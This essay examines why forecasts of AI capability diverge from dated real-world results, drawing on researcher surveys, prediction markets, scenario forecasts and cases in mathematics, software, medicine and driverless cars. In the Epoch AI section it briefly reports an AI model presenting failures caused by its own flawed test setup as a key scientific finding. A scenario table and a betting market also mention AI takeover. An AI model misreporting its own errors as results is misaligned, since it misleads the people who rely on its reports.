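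Cheap labour could also save time for builders who are already willing to pay for speed. *The Oxford Olympics Study 2024* (Budzier and Flyvbjerg, 2024) reports, for example, that the Games run 159% over budget on average but only 0.34% over schedule, all of it from Tokyo's postponement during the pandemic. The organisers can't normally move the opening ceremony, so they spend more when something goes wrong. With abundant AI labour, many more projects could afford to do the same.

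Permission is harder to speed up. Even if an AI had designed the Covid vaccine in an hour instead of two days, the trial would still have had to wait for volunteers to fall ill. Faster kinds of trial would need regulators' agreement. Better engineers might have prevented the fire at Monju, but they could not have done much about the protests and court cases, which held up the restart for more than four years after the operator announced it in 2000.

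Abundant labour could make the last problem, a lack of customers, worse. Some of the Japanese topics failed because something better came along. For example, experts in 1992 expected an international network of digital telephone lines by 2004, but by then other technology had made it unnecessary. If AI speeds up invention, planners will have more reasons to drop a project halfway through. A swarm that took decades to build would have to remain the best use of the machines throughout.

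## How do surveys, markets and scenario writers separate "could" from "did"?

The delays in the last section are easy to date because the projects are over. With advanced AI, forecasters can separate "could" from "did" only by how they word their questions, and small differences in wording can change the answer by decades. In one survey, two questions about what its designers thought was almost the same event produced dates 69 years apart.

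### Two questions to AI researchers

For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had recently published in one of six leading AI conferences and journals. They ran the survey in October 2023. Katja Grace leads AI Impacts, a research project that has run similar surveys since 2016.

The survey defines capability well for small tasks. It lists 39 tasks, such as folding laundry or building a website that takes payments, and counts a task as feasible if one of the best-funded AI labs could get a machine to do it within a year. This specifies who does the task, what resources they have and how long they get. Respondents had to ignore whether any lab would choose to do it.

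The survey also has two questions about AI in general. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labour (FAOL) arrives when every occupation is fully automatable, meaning that somebody could build machines to do it better and more cheaply than human workers. Both questions exclude work where being human is itself an advantage, such as jury service, and include the instruction to "think feasibility, not adoption". Respondents were randomly assigned one of the two questions, and 1,714 researchers answered the HLMI question and 774 the FAOL question.

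| Survey | HLMI, 50% chance by | FAOL, 50% chance by | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

If an occupation is made up of tasks, machines that can do every task can also do every occupation, so FAOL should arrive with HLMI or before it. Grace and colleagues call the result surprising and say they don't know what explains it. The two groups disagreed much less about the earliest plausible dates. One group gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027, and the other gave FAOL a 10% chance by 2037.

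### Why the answers differ

Part of the difference could come from the way people answer questions about dates. Half of the respondents gave the chance that a milestone would arrive within a fixed number of years, and the other half gave the number of years until the chance reached 10%, 50% and 90%. For HLMI, the 50% date was 34 years away with the first method and 17 with the second. The format doubled the wait, but it moved the date by much less than the 69-year difference.

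The format also makes 2116 less meaningful than it looks. Respondents who got fixed years usually gave answers for 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, so their answers stopped at 2073. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves, so for these respondents any date in the next century comes from the shape of the curve.

Only the HLMI question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption, so some FAOL respondents may have allowed for a war or other disaster. But this would explain most of the difference only if they expected a disruption that set research back by decades, and nothing else in the survey suggests that they did.

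The order of the questions probably mattered more. Before respondents estimated when FAOL would arrive, they estimated when truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers would be automated, and named an occupation they thought would be among the last. Respondents who got the HLMI question had been thinking about individual tasks. The researchers expected machines to do the last of the 39 tasks around 2050, and to match surgeons and AI researchers later than that. One group therefore expected machines to match surgeons after the other expected them to outperform humans at every task. The two groups already disagreed before they reached the general question. One possible reason is that "task" suggests something short and well specified, while a job includes many vague responsibilities.

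The preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) suggests two more explanations, based on the team's experience of testing the questions, but the journal version leaves both out. One is that people include physical work when they think about occupations but not when they think about tasks. The respondents' suggestions for the last occupation to be automated don't support this very well, because researchers who saw physical work as the main obstacle would more likely have named manual jobs such as plumbing. The most common category, with 91 answers, was computing and mathematics, the respondents' own line of work. Science came next with 77, followed by medicine, management and the arts.

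The other explanation is that people read "automatable" as "automated", despite the instruction. This is plausible because "full automation of labour" sounds like a description of an economy without workers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, makes the same mistake when it says that the FAOL estimate requires economic deployment as well as capability. Since specialists in forecasting have misread the question, researchers who spend only fifteen minutes on the survey could misread it too.

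But if this were the whole explanation, the researchers would expect people to keep doing some jobs for seventy years after machines could do every job better and more cheaply. In *AI Impacts Survey December 2023 Edition*, Mowshowitz says that the contrast "makes no sense" and that the two events could not meaningfully happen so far apart. A long gap is slightly less absurd than it sounds, because the slowest occupation sets the date for *full* automation and a few legally protected professions could delay that date for a long time, but seventy years is still hard to defend.

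The 69 years is the difference between the answers of two groups who were probably imagining different things. Nobody in the survey gave that number, so it is not an estimate of how long it takes to put a new ability to use.

Other questions in the same survey provide better evidence, because respondents were told to assume that HLMI had already arrived. The median respondent gave a 20% chance that global technological progress would become dramatically faster within two years of HLMI, and an 80% chance that it would within thirty. For AI vastly better than humans at every profession, the medians were 10% and 60%. A typical AI researcher in 2023 thus saw a transformed world within two years of human-level AI as a serious possibility, but thought it would probably take longer.

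These opinions are now three years old. AI Impacts has since published the results of its 2024 survey as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, and its subtitle says that advanced AI is coming "sooner than we thought". In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace explains that the surveys use almost identical questions every year to measure how opinions change. This is sensible, but it means that later surveys can't settle what people understand by "fully automatable", though asking the same person for both dates might.

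### Asking one person for two dates

In a later survey from the series in the last section, the *Science and Technology Foresight Survey* (2005), Japan's National Institute of Science and Technology Policy (NISTEP) asked 2,300 experts about 858 topics. For each topic, the same experts estimated both when the technology would work ("technological realisation") and when people would be able to use it in products and services ("social application").

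Earlier Japanese surveys included the stage in the topic itself. One topic was the "practical application" of ways to stop cancer from spreading. The 2005 survey changed this to effective technology for stopping the spread, so an expert could say that a treatment would work by 2015 but reach patients only after 2025. Because the same expert gave both dates, differences in who answered or in how they understood the topic can't explain the gap. The experts also said how much government help each stage would need and what kind, such as research money or a change in the rules, which gives some idea of what they thought would delay a technology.

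The dates are rather coarse because experts chose from bands, and the later ones, 2016–2025 and 2026–2035, were ten years wide. An expert who chose those two bands for the two stages could have had in mind a gap of anywhere from one to nineteen years. If both dates fell in the same band, the answers showed no gap.

"Social application" is also an easy standard to meet. A technology meets it once people can use it in a product, normally in whichever country does so first. Solar cells would have met it in the 1950s, when engineers began putting them on satellites, decades before solar power was common. Japan's second date therefore comes after the know-how exists but can come long before the technology is common. For a Dyson swarm, a single collector whose power is sold to a space station might count.

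A more recent survey, *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), looked at whether people disagree about AI itself or about what will follow from it. It covered American adults and the staff of Anthropic, the AI company that published the study. Among the adults, 39% expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 91% of the staff. Only 5% of American workers, but more than half of the staff, expected it to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then.

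In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was very similar in strength. The two groups seem to disagree mainly about what AI will be able to do, and much less about how that would affect jobs. Both could be wrong about the effect on jobs.

The answer to a carefully worded question can still be misreported. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of AI experts, announced in *Introducing LEAP*, what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI had come closest to a "rapid" scenario. The average answer was 23%. The institute first reported this as the probability of rapid progress, then corrected its report after readers objected. If every panellist were certain that 23% of the others would call progress rapid whatever happened, the average answer would still be 23%, but it would contain no information about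 how fast AI was going to improve.

### Betting on a Dyson sphere

On Manifold, people bet with a play currency called mana. In April 2025, the market based on Christiano's numbers gave these odds for an AI capable of building a Dyson sphere:

| Outcome | Price |
|---|---|
| By 2030 | 8% |
| By 2035 | 30% |
| By 2040 | 40% |
| By 2050 | 49% |
| Never, or later than 2050 | 54% |

The last two outcomes are opposites, as one trader pointed out, yet their prices add up to 103%. Somebody could have bet against both for 97 mana and been sure to collect 100. In a busy market a trader would have taken this profit at once. Here it was too small to bother with, since the bets might not pay out until 2050.

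The market had 48 traders and a volume of about 9,300 mana when Manifold was giving new users 1,000 mana for signing up, so one person could move the price a long way. One trader had offered to bet up to 1,500 mana at 80% or 85% that the milestone would come after 2050 or never, far above the 54% the market later showed. The 40% for 2040 matches Christiano's figure exactly and may partly reflect his forecast, which appears in the market's description.

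When a trader asked whether the AI only had to be able to plan the sphere, the market's creator said that it had to be capable of "wielding productive capacity" to build it. This requires the means as well as the know-how, but sets no time limit. Another trader asked how anyone would test for such a capability. Someone suggested asking instead whether an AI would begin serious construction by a given date, which would have moved the question to the decision stage. The creator asked for better ideas for settling the bets.

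The creator had also promised to resolve the question by its spirit rather than its strict wording, so traders were betting partly on one person's future opinion, much as members of the expert panel had to predict one another's opinions.

Manifold's *Will human civilization build a Dyson Sphere before 2100?* has much clearer rules. The structure must capture and use at least 1% of the Sun's output, and three independent space agencies must confirm it. A swarm built by a rogue AI counts. One trader asked whether it would count even if the AI had wiped out all life on Earth, and the answer was yes, although there would probably be no space agencies left to confirm it. The price in April 2025 was 11%.

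The two markets give a 49% chance of a capable AI by 2050 and an 11% chance of a sphere by 2100. Together, these prices imply that the chance of such an AI leading to a sphere within the following fifty years is at most 11/49, or about 22%. Someone could hold that view, perhaps because they expect people to refuse. But it is more likely that two small groups never compared their answers. The second market had only nine traders and a volume of 893 mana, and its creator expected the price to become reliable after 15 or 20 people had taken part.

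Metaculus is a forecasting site where people compete for accuracy instead of betting. In *Five years after AGI, will a Dyson swarm be under construction?*, will_aldred (2024) asked Metaculus users whether building would have started by then. In November 2025, 46 forecasters put the chance at 0.3%.

| Question | Stage | Forecast | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI capable of building a Dyson sphere by 2040 (Manifold, April 2025) | Know-how and means | 40% | 48 |
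| Swarm under construction five years after AGI (will_aldred, November 2025) | Decision | 0.3% | 46 |
| Sphere captures 1% of sunlight before 2100 (Manifold, April 2025) | Completion | 11% | 9 |

The 0.3% figure comes from *Five Years After AGI* (2024), a Metaculus series of 33 questions. By default, forecasters are to assume that AGI does not cause human extinction, so a swarm that an AI built after killing everyone would count for the Manifold question but not for this one. The question also covers only five years, so a forecaster could think a swarm almost certainly won't be started in that time and still expect construction to begin the following year.

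On a related question, 28 forecasters expected humanity to use about 422,000 terawatt-hours of energy a year five years after AGI, with a range from 243,000 to 967,000. People now use roughly 175,000, so the central forecast is about 2.4 times as much. A full swarm needs 44 doublings of current use, while the central forecast amounts to only about one and a quarter and the top of the range to about two and a half.

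These forecasters may still believe in an industrial explosion, since their answer is close to that of Binder, who does. On his timetable, energy production would be a little under three times as large five years after AI can do human work. Anyone who accepts that timetable should also think that five years is probably too soon for a Dyson swarm.

Forty people also estimated the chance that, five years after AGI, another spacecraft would have overtaken Voyager 1 as the most distant from Earth. They put it at 0.8%. Epoch AI quotes a prediction by the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra that a civilisation of superhuman AIs will likely develop technologies like "near-light-speed spacecraft" within a year or two. Light takes about a day to reach Voyager 1, so a ship at half the speed of light would pass it in about two days. If Cotra meant that the AIs would launch such a ship, the forecasters disagreed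 with her almost completely, unless they expected superhuman AIs to arrive years after AGI. But there may be no disagreement if by "develop" she meant only producing a design that would work.

### Separate milestones in scenarios

Scenario writers have more room for definitions than people who write betting markets. In the AI Futures Project's test for an Automated Coder, the company must prefer losing all its human software engineers to losing its AI. The word "all" matters because a company today would give up a few engineers before it gave up its compilers, the programs that turn code into something a computer can run. It wouldn't give up all its engineers, since compilers are useless without someone to write the code. To pass the test, AI must be able to do the work without human engineers.

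The test also separates capability from adoption quite well, since slow adoption elsewhere in the economy doesn't affect the answer. One weakness is that the answer depends on how many engineers are left. If a company has already cut its staff from a thousand to ten, losing the last ten would matter little, so the company might pass the test with AI that would have failed it a few years earlier.

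Kokotajlo (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. They gave several reasons, including faster growth in the length of the programming tasks that AI can complete. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of how long the tasks that an Automated Coder completes with 80% success would need to be, from tasks that take a person three years to tasks that take one year.

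Their next milestone is an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and both men moved their median forecasts for it about a year and a half earlier. This milestone concerns only ability, so an AI inside one company could meet it without controlling any factories, while the rest of the world carried on as before.

The blogger Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, separates the stages further in *My AI Opinions*. He defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He then estimates the time from AGI to several later events.

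| Event after AGI | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 75% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI actually does half of knowledge-work jobs | 3 years | 10 years | no estimate |
| AI is obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields | 1 year | 4 years | 10 years |
| AI could advance technology by a century in one year, given labs and factories | 2 years | 10 years | 50 years |
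| Humans could no longer stop an AI that wanted to eliminate them | 3 years | 10 years | 50 years |

The first row is what Alexander calls the diffusion gap. He bases it on the personal computer, which took about 20 years to go from being invaluable in most jobs to being present in most of them. He halves that figure because AI has spread faster so far. AI could also speed up its own adoption by doing the work of the IT department a company would otherwise have to hire. His main reason for expecting a longer gap is regulation, although he notes that regulation has delayed even Waymo's driverless cars by only about five years.

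He expects genius-level AI after four years and widespread use of ordinary AGI after ten, so his estimates imply that AI will probably surpass every human expert before ordinary AGI is widely used. If so, a forecaster who waited for AGI to affect employment figures would notice it too late to predict genius-level AI.

The third row is closest to Christiano's Dyson sphere. Alexander calls it "Bostromian superintelligence", after the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and defines it as an AI that could achieve a century's progress in a year *if* somebody gave it independent control of resources such as labs and factories. An AI can meet this definition without having those resources, so the date given for it is not a date for anything it might build.

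Alexander's best argument for a long wait also concerns the means. Progress normally requires many people to work with one generation of technology before anyone can invent the next. If each generation takes more than a year to spread, even a very intelligent AI can't fit a hundred of them into a year. He answers that the pace has already increased, and that people now discover more in a year than they did in the century after 4100 BC. This shows there is no fixed speed limit, but it isn't much evidence for a further hundredfold increase, because the earlier one took thousands of years and required a much larger population.

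Separate estimates like these can still mislead a reader who adds them together. Alexander's medians are 2034 for AGI and ten more years for superintelligence, which add up to 2044. But the scenario he considers most likely has AGI in 2031 and superintelligence in the late 2030s. These dates are consistent because his medians also allow for many slower outcomes, in which something goes wrong or takes much longer than expected.

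### Waiting for the Sun

Another way to avoid arguing about "capable" is to forecast physical events. *On Eating the Sun* argues for this because everybody would agree on whether machines had taken the Sun apart, while it has become hard to know what people mean by AGI. AI already meets one possible definition, answering maths questions better than the average person, and another, earning $100 billion in profit, is a lawyer's definition.

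Nobody can use the answer. The essay's prediction covers the next 10,000 years, and even that is described there as conservative. A Dyson swarm would come sooner, but by the time three space agencies had measured its collectors capturing 1% of the Sun's output, it would be far too late to prepare for the AI that had built them.

A physical event also tests capability only if a capable AI would cause it. *On Eating the Sun* assumes that advanced AI would want the Sun's resources, so it takes an intact Sun to mean that the technology is not ready. But the Sun would also be intact if people had decided to leave it alone. A forecaster who saw no Dyson swarm in 2100 would know that nobody had built one, but would have learned much less about whether anyone could.

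The essay suggests that other material thresholds may correspond to earlier stages of AI, though it doesn't name any. Energy use, the subject of the Metaculus question, is one candidate. Governments already publish the figures every year, and rapid growth would show up long before a swarm did. But energy use is less closely tied to AI, since a cheap new kind of reactor could also raise it.

### Working out the time from stated assumptions

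Epoch AI proposed a different remedy in a July 2026 essay. The forecaster first defines one technology concretely. The essay's example is a probe that lands in another star system, copies itself from local materials and launches the copies onward at a large fraction of the speed of light. The forecaster then states assumptions about AI, for instance that it can replace any remote worker and that each AI worker needs one H100, a common type of AI chip. Other assumptions could cover the number of workers, their speed and the machines they control. Finally, the forecaster estimates how long these workers would take to develop the technology, or what resources they would need.

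This would have helped the traders on Manifold, because the word "capable" had to cover both whether AI would have its own factories in 2040 and how long a billion AI workers would need with today's factories. Two traders could have disagreed about the first question and still agreed on the second.

The first of three objections Epoch AI considers is that people have already done this kind of forecasting. It replies that most earlier forecasters estimate economic growth, which is a poor guide to particular technologies. If we knew only that the world economy had become a hundred times larger, we still wouldn't know whether people could upload their brains or reach other stars. Measured growth could even fall in a fully automated economy because of how statisticians adjust for prices. Exploratory engineering does deal with particular technologies, but usually without assumptions about AI,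 with Binder's solar study as an exception.

The second objection is that the future is too uncertain for any of this to be useful. Besides rockets and satellites, Epoch AI points to the general record of futurists, which it thinks "really doesn't look so bad". It adds that its task is easier than theirs, because it only has to show that a plausible route exists, not when anyone will take it. The last step of the method does require a time, but this is a duration counted from when the assumed AI exists, so it can be right even if the AI arrives decades later than anyone expects. It remains uncertain when the AI will arrive and whether anyone would want to use it in this way.

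The third objection is that nobody can model superintelligence, just as a beginner at chess can't predict a grandmaster's moves. Epoch AI answers by considering a minimum case, a billion AIs that are each at least as good as the best human experts at virtually every cognitive task. If those AIs could build molecular nanotechnology within a few years, a billion much smarter AIs could too. Economists reason the same way when they argue that AI no better than humans could make the world economy grow by more than 30% a year.

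This is a good answer, but if the billion experts would need fifty years, a superintelligence might still find a quicker way that no expert had thought of. Epoch AI accepts this, and says that such a result would at least show what people actually disagree about. Anyone who still expected nanotechnology in three years would have to explain what the smarter AI could do that a billion experts could not. Better designs would be a more convincing explanation than faster testing, since they could plausibly come from more intelligence, whereas a test that has to run for a year would take just as long.

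Nobody can score an estimate of this kind until the assumed AIs exist, so in that respect it is no better than a bet on the Sun. But other people can check its reasoning immediately. For example, critics used a nineteenth-century formula to show that Armstrong and Sandberg's schedule for mining Mercury would melt the equipment.

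## Where does the gap appear in AI systems already in use?

Unlike the AI in those forecasts, today's AI has already produced some results that we can date. The time between an AI being able to do its part of a job and the result has ranged from a day to many years. This wait mostly grows with the amount of work needed outside the computer, such as getting colleagues' approval, running trials on patients or assembling a fleet of cars.

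### A proof in a day

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found the proof with Claude, the company's AI. It is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

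Verifying the proof took four checks. Experts had vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that the code proved exactly the library's statement, because a correct proof of a slightly different statement would not have counted. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, also accepted the proof, and two of them have themselves been proved unable to accept a false proof.

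The execution lag was so short because producing the proof was the whole task. Nobody had to buy equipment, ask for permission or wait for anything to grow. Nearly all of the delay came earlier, at the know-how stage. In August, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) described an attempt by Claude on the same problem, which failed but improved a long-standing result on a related question. The proof existed a little over three months later, and its correctness was certain a day after that.

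People's understanding of the proof is further behind. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) is a 265-page draft guide that tries to explain the proof in the style of ordinary mathematics, but it still rests on thirteen assumptions that it doesn't prove. Knowing that the Riemann hypothesis is true was immediately enough to make theorems that had assumed it unconditional, but anyone who wanted mathematicians to understand why it is true would say the work is unfinished.

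### Developers who felt faster

A program also exists only inside a computer, but most professional programs belong to large projects, where new code has to fit the existing code and another person usually has to approve it. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, tested how much AI helped with this kind of work. They are from METR, which measures what AI systems can do. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 real tasks from projects they had worked on for five years on average. For each task, a simulated coin flip determined whether the developer could use AI.

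The tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had done so by 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted a cut of nearly 40%. The developers wrote less code themselves but spent time writing prompts, waiting for answers and correcting them, and they accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions.

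The AI models in the trial had impressive scores on standard coding tests, so a forecaster relying on those scores would have expected a speed-up. But the trial was small, and its data were consistent with tasks taking anywhere from 2% to 39% longer. The setting was also hard for AI, because the projects averaged more than a million lines of code and the developers knew far more about them than was available to any model.

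METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. With AI, ten people from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time and newcomers took 4% less, but both uncertainty ranges include no effect. The bigger difficulty was that developers had become reluctant to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do unaided, and some refused to take part, although lower pay may also have put them off. One developer completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI.

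The spread of AI tools therefore made their effects harder to measure. The second experiment missed many of the people and tasks that AI helps most, and METR considers its estimates a likely lower bound.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) avoids the problem by giving everyone the same task and comparing two AI models. Participants had eight hours to speed up a script that gives an AI model extra training. People with Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as people with the older Claude Opus 4.6 got in eight. This is good evidence that newer models help more, but it doesn't show how fast anyone would have been without AI. The script's running time is also very easy to measure, unlike the quality of most software.

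Even when developers get faster, their employers may not gain as much. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 300 million records of coding activity, meetings and other work from 718 firms, which had adopted AI coding tools at different times. The tools raised coding productivity, but the gains didn't fully carry over to the firms' software output. Review was the bottleneck with AI agents, which can carry out a series of steps by themselves. Colleagues took longer to check the code, commented more and asked for revisions more often.

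### Research at the AI companies

AI developers have early access to the best models and strong reasons to use them, so they should have some of the shortest lags. Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI wrote most of its production code but had not significantly sped up the lab's progress. The news site Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026) that the lab's internal measure of AI capability had kept rising at a steady rate.

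A Chinese article, Huxiu's *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026), reports that by September AI was completing 91.3% of code changes at the lab, but only 11.9% of the changes submitted for approval counted as fully autonomous. The lab counted a change as autonomous if it took fewer than three rounds of human instruction. In the other 88.1%, people set the direction, corrected the AI repeatedly or rewrote important parts. A change that needed three short instructions counts the same as one that an engineer largely rewrote, so the 88.1% measures how often people were involved but not how much of the work they did.

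In late November, The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reported a more optimistic view from the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu. He called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to design, train and debug its successors, a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. The two accounts could both be true, since AI may have kept progress steady when it would otherwise have slowed, or may have begun to matter more after September. But METR's first trial gives reason for caution about people's impressions of how much AI has helped them, and the October report was at least based on a measurement.

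Anthropic's code output has grown much more than the pace at which its models improve. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates how fast the models are improving. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, summarises the result as roughly twice the previous pace on well-defined tasks, with AI responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous pace, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks. Outsiders can't check it properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

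Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering, shows how a large gain in one part of a job can become a small gain overall:

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

Here p is the share of the original time spent on the part AI speeds up, s is how many times faster that part becomes, and S is the speed-up of the whole job. Suppose writing code used to take four sevenths of the time needed to improve a model, and AI makes it eight times faster. If everything else takes as long as before, the whole job goes twice as fast. Even if writing code took no time at all, the job would go only 2.3 times as fast.

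Four sevenths is just the value that makes Anthropic's figure fit METR's, and shipping eight times as much code isn't the same as writing code eight times as fast. But the law explains why a company can automate most of its coding and still not see progress explode. Huxiu applies it to the physical parts of AI research, where training a large model takes months and expanding a data centre can take years. Lorica, however, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. That is plausible if AI is also taking over other parts of the research, since p then keeps rising.

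### Complete pieces of work

A developer who uses AI still does part of the job, and it is harder for an AI to do the whole assignment to the standard an employer expects. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested this on the work of their own organisation, Epoch AI. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that six models were given 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles.

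The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. A score of 100% would have meant that Epoch AI could hand the task over. Hong and colleagues warn that 65% doesn't mean the models are 65% of the way to that point, because the criteria they met may be the easier ones. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing so little room to answer that 22% of the runs produced nothing. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models met the standard for employees, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's general index of capability.

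Epoch AI was willing to use the models, but they weren't yet good enough, so this wasn't an execution lag. A forecaster who took high benchmark scores as proof that AI could do the job would have dated the know-how too early and then blamed slow adoption for the difference.

Fable 5.1 did pass one task, making basic charts. It could usually make an acceptable one at the first attempt, so Hong and colleagues removed chart-making from the test, and Epoch AI now partly automates it in its daily work. Epoch AI apparently had little trouble adopting the AI once it was good enough, but the organisation is a small research group that studies AI, and nobody outside it has to approve its charts.

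The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports results on a broader range of work, using real freelance projects in areas such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human judges decide whether the AI's work is at least as good as a paid professional's. The best AI passed on 2.5% of projects when the test came out. Claude Fable 5 later passed on 15.8%, but it still failed about five projects in six.

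All of these tests cover only work done on a computer. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, considers Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, but he defines AGI as matching most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do with a computer. He points out that this definition leaves out most jobs, in which using a computer is only one task among many.

### A drug that has to wait for patients

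Rentosertib is a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that gradually scars the lungs. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose both the protein to target and the molecule to target it with. This work took about 18 months and ended in February 2021. In *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3...* (2026), the company announced that the first patient in a Phase 3 trial, normally the last before approval, had received the drug on 9 September 2026. The lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if things go well.

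The drug would then reach the market in 2029 or 2030, about nine years after Insilico settled on the molecule. As with the Covid vaccine, faster design would not have shortened that wait, because in the later steps people have to take the drug and doctors have to measure its effects. In an earlier trial with 71 patients, which the company's researchers described in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, those on the highest daily dose did better over twelve weeks than those on a placebo. But the groups were small, and twelve weeks is short for a disease that lasts years.

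Only some of the nine years count as execution lag, because Insilico needs the trials to find out whether its drug works. In February 2021 the company had a promising molecule, but about nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never reach the market. Much of the know-how in medicine isn't stored on computers, so a cleverer AI couldn't look it up.

Better AI could still shorten the trials by finding drugs with much larger effects. Trials of those drugs would need fewer patients and might show results sooner. But few drugs will have the advantages that got the Covid vaccines through their trials in less than a year.

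### Thirty years of driverless cars

In 1995, researchers from Carnegie Mellon University crossed the United States in a car whose computer did 98% of the steering, while they worked the accelerator and brakes. Driverless cars were still far from ready, because a car without a driver has to cope with everything, and the remaining 2% was the hard part. In 2004, the American military's research agency offered a prize for a driverless vehicle that could travel about 230 kilometres across a desert, and the best entry got less than 12. Five vehicles completed a similar course the next year.

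Google started its own project, now called Waymo, in 2009. It gave a blind man a ride alone through Austin, Texas, in 2015, and opened a driverless service to the public in the suburbs of Phoenix in October 2020. Most of the 25 years from the first long demonstration to that service went into making the cars capable; in 1995, nobody had a finished product for regulators to hold back.

After 2020, the delay had more to do with means and permission. California did not let Waymo charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco until August 2023. Two months later, a car from its rival Cruise hit a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked down, and dragged her along the road. The state suspended Cruise's permits, and Cruise's owner, General Motors, gave up on the robotaxi business the following year.

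Waymo gave about 10,000 rides a week in May 2023 and, according to its own figures, more than 400,000 a week by February 2026. The number doubled roughly every six months, although growth was slower in the last year. Even so, its 15 million rides in 2025 were only about as many as Uber's drivers provide worldwide in ten hours.

The table compares the three fields for which we have dates. It leaves out software because the studies of software measure changes in speed and give few dates for particular results.

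| Field | Needed outside the computer | AI could do its part | Result | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Almost nothing | 20 November 2026 | Certified proof, 21 November 2026 | 1 day |
| Medicine | Patients, trials, approval | February 2021 | Approved drug, 2029 or 2030 if all goes well | about 9 years |
| Transport | Cars, depots, permits | October 2020 | Common use, not yet | over 6 years so far |

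Part of the difference comes from what counts as finished. In this table, mathematics needs only one proof and medicine one approval, but transport needs a great many cars. If one public service were enough, Waymo would have met the standard in 2020. The choice of standard doesn't explain the whole pattern, though, because one approved drug still takes about nine years longer than one certified proof. The gap would be much larger for a Dyson swarm than for taxis, because everything after the design is physical work.

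### Do organisations set the pace?

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. They call AI transformative, expect it to keep improving quickly and take seriously the prospect that it will automate AI research, though they don't assume that this would lead to superintelligence. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's abilities on tasks with verifiable results and on open-ended tasks.

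The evidence for the gap is strong. Within a month of each other, one AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis and Epoch AI reported that another had mistaken its own setup error for a scientific finding. The two models came from different companies, but Epoch AI's tests found the same weakness in Anthropic's models, which did better at clearly defined work, such as coding, than at work that required judgement.

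The claim about organisations has less support than it first seems to. Chen and Stratton's study is the clearest evidence for it, because the firms had code that they couldn't review fast enough. But the developers in METR's first trial were free to use AI as they liked, and lost time partly because the output was unreliable. Epoch AI's tests also found a lack of capability. Google DeepMind's 88.1% could support either explanation, since it doesn't separate changes that needed human help from changes that people chose to supervise.

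The main obstacles to selling rentosertib now are the time it takes to learn what the drug does to people and the rules that require this before it can be sold. The drug supports only half of the claim, because capability isn't what delays it now, but neither is a company's slowness to reorganise. Capability was the main limit on driverless cars until about 2020, and permits, vehicles and public trust have mattered more since then.

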